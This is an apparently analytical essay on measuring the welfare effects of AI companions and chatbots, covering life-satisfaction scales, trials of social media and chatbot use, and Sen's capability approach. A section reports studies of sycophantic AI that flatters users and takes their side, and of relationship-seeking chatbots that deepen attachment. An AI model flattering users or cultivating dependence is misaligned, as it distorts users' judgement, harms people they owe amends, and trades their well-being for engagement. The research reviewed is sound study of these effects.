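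Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that they could reverse the standard results in all of them with transformations they considered plausible. In a companion paper, they looked for pairs of groups that could be ranked without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, and found none.

One reply is to compare medians. Relabelling the scale does not change who is in the middle, so the reversals disappear if researchers interpret the same estimates as describing the median, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out. This works for ranking groups, but not for the WELLBY, which needs an average to multiply by the number of people. The OECD also recommends averages because the median of an eleven-point scale barely responds to change.

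*A Happy Probability* (2024) seems to offer a better reply. It argues that small departures from equal steps in people's scales may make no practical difference, so the useful question is how close the scales come to having equal steps, which researchers can test.

### How evenly people space the numbers

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether 1,127 people in the United States and the UK treated the steps on a life satisfaction scale as equal. Participants first rated their life satisfaction, then placed a slider for each number on a line so that the gaps between the sliders matched the gaps they had had in mind. The sliders began in random positions, so the screen layout did not suggest equal spacing.

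Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unequal the steps are with an index, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest value it could take. Equal steps score 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance scores 1. Among the 883 participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was about 0.17. Around 36% said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal. Imagining the spacing of one's own answers is a strange task, so it helps that quite different methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which produced an index of about 0.14.

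They then reran 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but only about 25% could be reversed by relabellings no more uneven than those people seem to use. Almost none of the statistically significant results on which the papers based their conclusions could be reversed in this way. This makes research on questions such as whether unemployment lowers life satisfaction more credible, and it considerably weakens Bond and Lang's objection.

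The average loss is much less robust in the invented case where half the users fall to 5 and half rise to 8. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, it vanishes if the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 shrink to about 0.7 each and the step from 7 to 8 grows to about 1.4. That relabelling scores only 0.06, well within the range of ordinary scale use. The loss can vanish because the app helps some users and harms others. If it had lowered some scores and raised none, no relabelling could have turned the loss into a gain. A regulator should therefore check, for every number on the scale, whether a larger share of users than of the comparison group is at or below it. If this is true at some numbers but not at others, the average alone is a poor basis for a ban.

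The estimated size of an effect on life satisfaction is less robust than its sign. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could change substantially under plausible relabellings of the satisfaction scale. The upper estimate of a WELLBY's value also depends on the size of an income effect, so the £650 million figure is less certain than the conclusion that users became less satisfied.

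### Different scales and moving scales

Even if the steps on the scale were equal, one person's 6 could still be another person's 8. Bond and Lang tested the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it. Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors have proposed correcting for this with calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, such as the life of a fictional person. Differences in these ratings should reflect how people use the scale.

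The simplest version assumes that each person's answer is

answer = a + b × true level

where a shifts the person's answers up or down and b stretches or squeezes them. Suppose a reference group rates two fictional lives at 4 and 8, and the app's user rates them at 5 and 7. She has squeezed four points into two, so her b is 0.5 and her a is 3. If her rating of her own life falls from 7 to 6, the corrected fall is from 8 to 6, which is twice as large and would count as two WELLBYs over a year instead of one.

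The correction depends on people seeing the fictional lives the same way and rating them by the standards they apply to their own. A respondent who thinks quiet village life sounds dreadful will give it a low score for reasons unrelated to how they use the scale. Some evidence suggests that each person uses scales in a similar way from one question to the next, as the method requires, but the simple version also assumes that each person's scale has equal steps.

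People may also change how they use the scale over time, as patients may when they get used to an illness. Some researchers try to detect this by asking people how satisfied they used to be. If a woman answered 6 ten years ago and 6 today, but now says her life back then was a 4, she may have raised her standards as her life improved. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik have used such memories to argue that flat national averages can hide real progress. But these memories may be wrong, and people who believe their lives have improved may remember the past as worse than it was.

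These problems distort long national trends the most. Over twenty years, the survey's respondents change, the statistics office may switch from telephone to web, and people's expectations shift. The starting point also matters. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that the share of people with low life satisfaction is still lower than five years ago, which was during the pandemic.

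A randomised trial avoids most of the problems caused by differences in how people use the scale. Chance puts people who tend to give high scores and people who tend to give low ones into both groups, so these habits roughly cancel out in the comparison. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows what such comparisons can recover when people with the same happiness may give different answers. Over a few months, people's standards also have less time to change, and any change caused by outside events, such as a recession, affects both groups.

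Randomisation cannot remove a change in scale use that the product itself causes. After six months with a companion that is always available and never seems bored, a user might judge her human friends more harshly and give the same life a lower score. Or she might come to expect less of people and give it a higher one, even if the app makes no deliberate attempt to influence her answers. Asking both groups calibration questions at the end of the trial would help to detect either shift. National averages offer no such check, because there is no otherwise identical country without the app. If average life satisfaction stayed flat through a decade in which most people acquired an AI companion, the companions might have had no effect, or people might have become lonelier and started giving a worse life the same score.

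## Trials in which people's choices and their well-being diverge

The companion app is an invented case, but in some real trials people's choices suggested that a product made them better off, while their reports of how they felt suggested the opposite. The early trials studied social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180. Across all American users, that mean implies a consumer surplus of about $31 billion every four weeks.

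About 61% of participants asked for less than $102 to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Researchers paid a random subset of this group to do so. Those who left Facebook scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective well-being than those who stayed. They also spent more time with family and friends, and knew less about the news.

Suppose that life satisfaction rose by the same 0.09 standard deviations, and that one standard deviation is 2 points. The gain is then 0.18 points for four weeks, worth about £180 per person at the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY. Yet these people had asked for up to $102, about £80 at the time, to make up for a loss they expected. The conversion is not very reliable for changes this small, but the two measures differ in the direction of the effect as well as its size.

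*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial about twenty times as large, run with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to stay off it for $25 a week. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Both groups deactivated, so the comparison separates the effect of the five extra weeks from the novelty of quitting.

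Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. On an index of the three answers, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small compared with that of the average psychological intervention, which improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations in a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Instagram users also spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, so their result compares Instagram with other apps rather than with time off the phone.

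Both trials took people off a platform while most of their friends stayed on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving together. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave the platform, and Instagram users would have paid $10. Being the only student without TikTok is worse than being at a college where nobody has it. Students may be unusually sensitive to what their peers do, so these figures might not hold for older users.

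### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

People can use a chatbot without having friends on the same service, so they have one less reason to stay with it, but a chatbot can itself behave like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how that affects people in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a "steering vector", which can make replies warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They made five versions, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

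Each person in a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could access earlier chats.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session this lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants with a relationship-seeking version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions also left people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Wanting and liking had started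 to diverge, as they do in addiction, though far more mildly.

The warmer versions had no measurable health benefit over the colder ones. They changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These results make a large average effect unlikely, but a small negative effect could still be costly. If life satisfaction fell by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 points, a million users would lose £1.3 billion worth of WELLBYs in a year, twice the loss in the invented companion app case.

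The averages also hide differences between people. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down over the month. Both rose for 45% of them, as one would hope with a good product, but 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions added about one person to this group for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The grouping depends only on how ratings moved over four weeks, so it does not show that these people were addicted.

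People who spent the month discussing politics ended it in slightly better emotional health than people who discussed their feelings, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also did better than a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, while those who discussed their feelings did about the same as that group. Talking to a chatbot about UK policy may therefore have benefited people. However, the comparison with the separate group is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-session and month-long studies.

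### Does more time with a chatbot make people lonelier?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them decide how long to talk beyond that. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

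People who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. This is the most alarming result in the trial, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to it.

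The randomised comparisons gave milder results. People assigned to the expressive voice chose to talk for longer than those assigned to text (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4). After adjusting for time spent, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent, though the difference in loneliness was only about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. Even this is hard to interpret because the voice itself affected how long people talked, so an analysis that adjusts for time no longer simply compares the randomised groups.

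Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the decline could have been seasonal. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* that chatbot studies often lack such a group. Researchers therefore know more about which kinds of chatbot are worse for people than about whether people would be better off without any.

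### Flattery and advice

The conflict between what users prefer and how it affects them is sharpest with sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a model about a real quarrel from their past. One version of the model endorsed what the participant had done, and the other disapproved.

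After talking to the flattering version, participants rated themselves about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale for being in the right, and about half a point lower for willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to return to it. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving replies, compared with 50% after the flattering ones.

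Cheng and colleagues measured judgement and willingness to make amends, not well-being, so their results do not show that people prefer an AI that harms them. The person most obviously harmed, rather than the user, is the one who never gets an apology. The study also had no neutral version of the AI, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

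*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, where flattery should do the most harm.

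People who used the flattering version of the chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). This measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They spent as much time with others as before and felt about as well understood by them. But people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattering group.

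The lower score could mean that people enjoyed their friends less, which is a loss even if the friends haven't changed. It could instead reflect only a change in how people used the scale, which calibration questions would help detect. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between the three versions in how good or bad people felt.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabelled, for three turns each. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. None of the 500 had been in the three-week trial, and they could hardly have learned from three turns how three weeks of use would affect them.

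Ordinary advice from AI seems to make little difference to people's well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 UK adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Their well-being had dipped temporarily after the conversation, but in the longer run it was no better or worse than the control group's. People whose model was given their personal details reported higher well-being than people whose model was not.

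In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation over five consecutive days with 992 people seeking relationship advice. They found that repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it. But every group had five sessions, so only personalisation was randomised. Their research questions were about closeness, reliance and disclosure, not whether people's lives went better.

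### Mistakes, other aims and traps

People who choose something that lowers their well-being may have made a mistake, may care about something besides how they feel, or may be responding sensibly to what everyone else is doing. These explanations have very different implications for preference satisfaction.

A mistake is a choice that people would take back if they understood its effects. The best sign of one comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. After four weeks away, people used Facebook less and wanted up to 14% less money to give it up again. They seem to have learned something, though the break may just have disrupted a habit. People's first impressions can also be wrong, as the shrinking appeal of the warmer chatbots shows. Because developers often train models on immediate reactions, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for an optional mode trained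 for long-term well-being.

People's mistakes count against using their choices to measure welfare. Defenders of this measure can still appeal to informed preferences instead, but they then have to find out what those preferences are.

People can also knowingly choose something that makes them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues surveyed about 2,700 people, asking which of two hypothetical options they would choose and which would give them higher well-being. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and left time for six.

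The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, people chose an option they expected to make them less happy, so mispredicted happiness can't explain the difference. Their predictions about other things, such as their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness, helped explain their choices. The choices were hypothetical, but they show that a gap between choice and happiness need not be an error. If anything, such a gap is evidence against treating happiness as the only thing that matters.

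This explanation fits Facebook fairly well, since someone might accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with the news. It fits flattery less well. People may value being understood for its own sake, but a model instructed to take their side would have seemed understanding whatever they had done. If they prefer the model because they believe it understands them, their preference is closer to a mistake.

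Finally, people can all end up worse off without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an evening is worth 6 to each person if nobody has a companion app and 4 if everyone has one, because friends go out less. A person who is the only one with the app gets 7, and a person who is the only one without it gets 1. Each person is better off with the app whatever the others do, so everyone gets it and ends up with 4 instead of 6. Each person's willingness to pay for the app would then reflect a benefit of 3 (4 minus 1), although each would be better off by 2 if nobody had it.

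A well-being trial can make the same error. If everyone already has the app, taking it away from a few randomly chosen people would lower their well-being in the evenings from 4 to 1, and the researchers would conclude that the app makes people happier. To detect the trap, they would have to randomise whole schools or towns or, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, ask people what they would pay for a change that applied to everyone. Those answers are still preferences. The trap is a good reason not to add up what individuals would pay, but it does not show that people are worse off when they get what they prefer. None of these chatbot trials tested for a trap.

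Payment data can't distinguish manufactured preferences from preferences that people form by learning how good a product is, but trials can help. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm chatbot found it less engaging over time and were no healthier after a month, but wanted more AI companionship in future. If they had simply learned that the chatbot was good for them, they should have enjoyed it at least as much as before or become healthier. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a product can create some of its own demand. The effect was about 6 points out of 100.

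### From weeks to years

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, so extending their results over years is mostly guesswork. Across all versions in the four-week chatbot trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.92 points a week. At that rate, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the entire length of the scale. The rise must slow eventually, but four weeks of data can't show when. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects of flattery grow or level off over months and years.

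Over time, widespread use of a technology can also change conditions that both groups in a trial share. If enough people spend their Friday evenings with a chatbot, the local pub quiz may end. People who never downloaded the app can't go either, so comparing users with non-users in the same town would not show this loss. Wages, prices and expectations of friendship could also shift for both groups.

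The small effects of leaving social media do not settle the argument about its role in young people's mental health. By one index that Allcott and colleagues cite, young people in 2022 were 0.37 standard deviations worse off emotionally than young people in 2008. Their own estimates of about 0.04 and 0.06 measure the effect of one adult leaving for five extra weeks while everyone else stays, so we can't use them to work out how different the years from 2008 to 2022 would have been without the platforms.

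The products also change. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. By the time a five-year trial of a current companion ended, the version it tested would no longer be sold.

A staggered launch can show effects that a short trial may miss, such as those of everyone's friends joining too. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so researchers could compare whole campuses that had it with campuses that did not. A study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, used this rollout and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to the later product. The developer of a companion app could make a similar study possible by launching it in some regions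 a year or two before others.

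## The capability approach and what people are able to do and be

Willingness to pay, mood and life satisfaction can recover after a loss only because the person has stopped hoping to regain it. Amartya Sen thought this disqualified desires and happiness as measures of welfare. He argued that a sense of what is feasible limits "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get", as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns recounts in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Someone who is hungry, ill and badly housed can still score high on happiness if they have learned to want little.

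Jon Elster, a social theorist, illustrated adaptive preferences in 1983 with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. Elster thought the fox's preference changed unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His account concerns only how the preference forms, so it would apply even if grapes were bad for foxes.

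In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable source of clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy and showed no anger about them until a government programme told them how other people lived. In a survey taken before the programme, they might well have said they were satisfied with their water.

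Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns quotes, includes the reference to well-being that Elster left out. A preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and if we think the person would not have formed it in better conditions. Khader also warns outsiders against seeing adaptation everywhere. A woman who accepts an unfair wage may know what she is owed and know that she would lose the job if she complained.

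The evidence that adaptation is common is mixed. In a study of British people born in 1970, Tania Burchardt found that aspirations depended on social background. Among 16-year-olds who could all have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who stayed. David Clark, reviewing research in poorer countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. It seems safest to check for adaptation in each case.

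### Wants that grow

Sen's argument concerns wants that are too small, but part of it also applies to the companion app, which increased its user's want from £5 a month to £40. If a want can change while the person's circumstances stay the same, its strength is a poor guide to those circumstances, whether it has grown or shrunk.

The women in Andhra Pradesh had a deprivation that anyone could check by testing the water, but a want that has grown may come with none. If the app's user still sees her friends on Fridays and could drop the app without much distress, an assessment of what she is able to do would show little wrong, even though the developer created £35 of her willingness to pay.

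Sen has a separate objection to that, which *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) explains with the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Perhaps her society barred women from civil engineering, or a village chief pressed her to want what he wanted, or an official chose for her. Even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, most people would think less of the outcome once they knew how it came about. Sen calls the way an outcome comes about the process aspect of freedom, and distinguishes it from the opportunity aspect, which is the range of options a person has. Like the village chief, the app's developer can interfere with a person's preferences while leaving all her options in place, so a measure of her options would not detect the interference.

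A person may come to want one thing more and another less. According to the United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, about 25% of people who regularly talk to AI characters say they have become less interested in forming human relationships. This figure doesn't show that the characters caused the change, because nobody compared these people with similar people who don't use such characters. If the characters did cause it, Sen's argument applies fully to a user who drifts away from her friends and gets used to it.

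### From goods to a capability set

Sen set out the formal structure of the approach in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). It starts from goods and ends with the lives that a person could lead:

- x is the bundle of goods that a person has, such as a loaf of bread.
- c(x) gives the characteristics of those goods, such as the calories in the bread. These are the same for everyone.
- f is the way the person uses those characteristics, which depends on her body and surroundings as well as her decisions.
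- b is the result, a list (or vector) of her functionings, the things she actually does or is, such as being well nourished.

Put together, these give

b = f(c(x))

Someone with a parasite that stops her absorbing nutrients can eat the same bread as her neighbour and still be undernourished. The goods and their characteristics are the same, but her f is different.

She usually has some choice about both the goods and how to use them. If X is the set of bundles she could obtain and F is the set of ways she could use them, her capability set is

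Q = { f(c(x)) for every f in F and every x in X }

A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings within her reach, though she will live only one of them. Sen rates how happy a combination makes her separately from how good it is, so the happiest life in the set need not be the best.

Suppose two neighbours each have four free hours and a bus ticket, and their friends live half an hour away by bus. The first neighbour can either spend three hours with friends or rest at home for four. The second uses a wheelchair and the bus has no ramp, so she can only rest at home. If both stay home, their functionings (what they do and are) are identical, and only their capability sets (the options open to each) show that the second had no choice.

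The standard example of this difference is fasting and starving. Ratti and Graves (2025) point out in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that people who fast and people who starve are alike in their functionings, because both lack food. But the person who fasts could eat, which makes their life very different. Sen sometimes includes this difference in the functioning itself, defining fasting as going without food when one could have had some.

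A conversion factor is anything that affects how far a person can turn a good into a functioning. Ratti and Graves list three kinds: personal (such as being able to read), social (such as norms about what girls should do) and environmental (such as climate). A bicycle gives someone far more freedom in the Netherlands than in a desert. A law that keeps children in school until 18 may do little for girls in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them.

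Ratti and Graves make conversion factors central to judging AI tools, because a tool can offer everyone the same service and still help only some of them. For example, UNDP reports that 53% of travellers surveyed in the European Union, India and the United States needed help with at least part of booking a trip online. When an office replaces its counter with an AI system, the people who could use only the counter lose a functioning, even if the new system is better for everyone else.

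### Who decides what goes on the list

The formulas do not specify which functionings to include, and some functionings are trivial or bad. Ratti and Graves point out that being able to become a hitman is a capability, and that nobody flourishes more because a government has expanded it.

Sen has always declined to supply a fixed list. He thinks that the right one depends on the purpose, and that the people concerned should settle it through public discussion. Nussbaum disagrees and names ten central capabilities:

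1. Life of a normal length
2. Bodily health
3. Bodily integrity, including safety from violence
4. Senses, imagination and thought
5. Emotions, including attachment to other people
6. Practical reason, which means forming and reflecting on one's own plan of life
7. Affiliation with others, on terms of respect
8. Relations with other species and nature
9. Play
10. Control over one's political and material environment

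Nussbaum argues that a government must bring every citizen up to a threshold level in all ten central capabilities, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to measure whether people have reached it.

Adaptation is a problem for Sen's procedure. As Robeyns explains, a group that has learned to expect little may leave important capabilities off its list because it thinks they are unattainable. People who have dealt only with automated services for ten years may not think to ask for a human one. Nussbaum's list avoids this problem, but it lets a philosopher decide what matters to everyone else, and Robert Sugden makes a similar objection to Sen's talk of lives that people "have reason to value". To judge AI products, a regulator could reasonably consult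 the public first and then check for omissions against Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

Agreeing on a list of capabilities does not settle what each one means. Ratti and Graves observe that technology can change how people understand a capability, as social media has changed what many people mean by friendship.

### What the Human Development Index includes

The best-known measure inspired by the approach is the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP has published since 1990 and to which Sen contributed. Statisticians score each country from 0 to 1 on health, education and income, using a fixed minimum and maximum for each. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product).

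Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 75. Health is scored on a scale from 20 to 85 years, so its health score is 55 ÷ 65 = 0.85. If its children can expect 15 years of schooling, out of a maximum of 18, and its adults have had 9, out of a maximum of 15, its education score is the average of 0.83 and 0.60, or 0.72. Income is scored on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, so an income of $20,000 per person scores 0.80. The country's HDI is then about 0.79, just below UNDP's "very high" threshold of 0.800.

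The HDI measures two functionings, long life and schooling, and uses income, a resource, to stand in for everything else. It is therefore a rough guide to capabilities and weak at detecting AI's effects on them. It would not change if a country's banks and clinics stopped employing anyone who could answer a question. Its income component also counts a pound that the companion app's developer earns from users' attachment the same as any other pound.

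UNDP devoted its 2025 report to AI. The report distinguishes tools, which make no choices for their users, from AI systems, which increasingly do. A person may be happy to delegate a decision today but cannot easily tell if the system later starts deciding differently. The report recommends using AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, steering innovation towards expanding people's agency, and investing in education and health. It also calls for new benchmarks that assess AI models by their contribution to human development.

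UNDP's *A Matter of Choice* (2025) reports a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. It asked how much control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became a bigger part of everyday life. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did. The answers about the future are forecasts, and the young may be wrong, but the question is closer to what Sen cares about than anything in the HDI.

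The next report, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, was published on 1 December 2026 and is about people and nature. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At that pace, the world would reach 0.800 around 2060 instead of around 2030. The report also introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Countries with a low HDI average 0.62 on this index and those with a very high HDI average 0.61, so countries that differ widely in health, schooling and income can score almost the same on a different measure.

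### Asking people what they can do

Health economists in Britain developed the ICECAP-A questionnaire to ask adults directly about their capabilities. Its five questions cover feeling settled and secure, love and friendship, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, worded in terms of what people can have or do. The answers on friendship, for example, range from being able to have "a lot" of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any.

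Five questions with four possible answers each give 1,024 combinations. To value them, researchers showed members of the British public descriptions of lives and asked which feature of each was best and which was worst. The scores run from 0 for no capability on any question to 1 for full capability on all five. The public's judgements determine how much each capability counts, but the score doesn't depend on what a respondent would pay for anything.

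The questionnaire is short enough to include in a trial of the companion app, and two of its questions, on friendship and independence, are very relevant. Its weakness is that it relies on self-reports. Someone who has never known much independence may say she has plenty, and people may interpret the four answer options differently. The app's user could also truthfully say that she can have a lot of love, friendship and support while thinking mainly of the app, so a regulator would need to add a question about her relationships with people.

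### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that works with any list of capabilities or functionings. It sets a minimum for each item, counts how many minimums each person falls below, and classifies a person as poor if that count reaches a second cutoff. UNDP's global Multidimensional Poverty Index applies this method to ten indicators, such as schooling and clean water, and counts a household as poor if it is deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators.

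Almost none of those ten would pick out a person in a rich country who has lost control of her affairs to automated systems. For an economy run largely by AI, four deprivations might serve better:

| Deprivation | A person has it if |
|---|---|
| No usable human alternative | she could not reach a person at her clinic, bank or benefits office within a week |
| No way to contest a decision | nobody with the power to change an automated decision would review it within a month |
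| No practical exit | leaving a service she relies on would cost her records, contacts or income that she could not replace |
| No human company | she could not spend an hour face to face with a friend or relative this week if she wanted to |

The limits of a week and a month are only illustrative, but the deprivations have some basis. In surveys UNDP cites, chatbots resolved only 22% of customers' issues. Today's systems are much better, but a more fluent chatbot doesn't help someone complaining that it turned her down. UNDP also recommends giving people time to question and verify automated decisions before they take effect, and describes terms of service that users must accept in full or lose access.

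Suppose the four deprivations have equal weight and the cutoff for poverty is two. Five people have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deprivations. The last three count as poor, so the incidence of poverty is

H = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

These three people have 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 of the possible deprivations. The average of these shares is the intensity:

A = (0.5 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.75

The index is the product of the two:

M = H × A = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

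The index also equals the number of deprivations among the poor, 9, divided by the 20 that five people could have in total. If the person with two deprivations acquires a third, the incidence stays at 0.6 but the index rises to 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A government that looked only at the number of poor people would miss the change. Breaking the index down by deprivation also shows whether, say, the lack of an appeal accounts for most of it.

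The second person's single deprivation does not count. It would count with a cutoff of one, and the index would be 0.5. A cutoff of three would give 0.35. Analysts should therefore report results for several cutoffs. They also need all the answers from the same people, because separate surveys of banking and loneliness can't show who has both problems.

In December 2026, UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* reported that the number of people in multidimensional poverty, as measured by the global index, had risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

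### Options that nobody takes

Capabilities are hard to measure mainly because people live only one of the lives open to them. A survey can record that a woman spent Friday at home, but not whether she could have gone out. Most indices therefore measure functionings as a proxy for capabilities. This works fairly well for the most basic functionings, since hardly anyone chooses to be malnourished and the few who fast are unlikely to distort a national average.

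Inferring what people can do from what they actually do works much less well for the things AI is likely to affect. Many people choose to spend Friday evening with a chatbot or let an AI agent do their banking. If an index treated time away from other people as a deprivation, it would count a contented hermit as poor. This is why the questions in the table are about what a person could do, but a respondent's answer may still be wrong. She may believe that her bank has no human staff because she has never managed to find the number, or assume that her friends would come if she called.

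Researchers can test some of these options by trying them. A regulator could have researchers pose as customers and see how long it takes to reach a person, or follow a sample of appeals and record how many change the decision. These tests would measure the first two deprivations in the table without relying on anyone's memory or hopes. The other two depend more on the individual. A trial that paid some users to leave the companion app for a month would show how hard it was to leave, though only for those who agreed to try.

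Even a complete record of people's options would not solve the problem Burchardt raises. The 16-year-olds in her study could all stay in education, so a measure of capability would have recorded them as equally free. If some of them had come to believe, because of deprivation, that sixth form was not for people like them, respecting their choice to leave would also mean accepting the effects of that deprivation. Robeyns suggests comparing aspirations across classes and genders, which can reveal a pattern of adaptation, but she doubts that statisticians can always remove it from the data.

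### Why counting options is not enough

Suppose a regulator somehow knew everyone's options. It would still have to say whether one set offers more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions for such a ranking, all of which sound reasonable:

- If two people have only one option each, they are equally free, whatever the options are.
- Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
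- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, never changes which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is the one that counts options. Suppose one woman can only talk to companion app A and another can only see her friends. The first condition implies that they are equally free. If both also get companion app B, which is nearly identical to A, the third condition implies that they are still equally free, even though one now chooses between two similar apps and the other between an app and her friends. Repeating this argument shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

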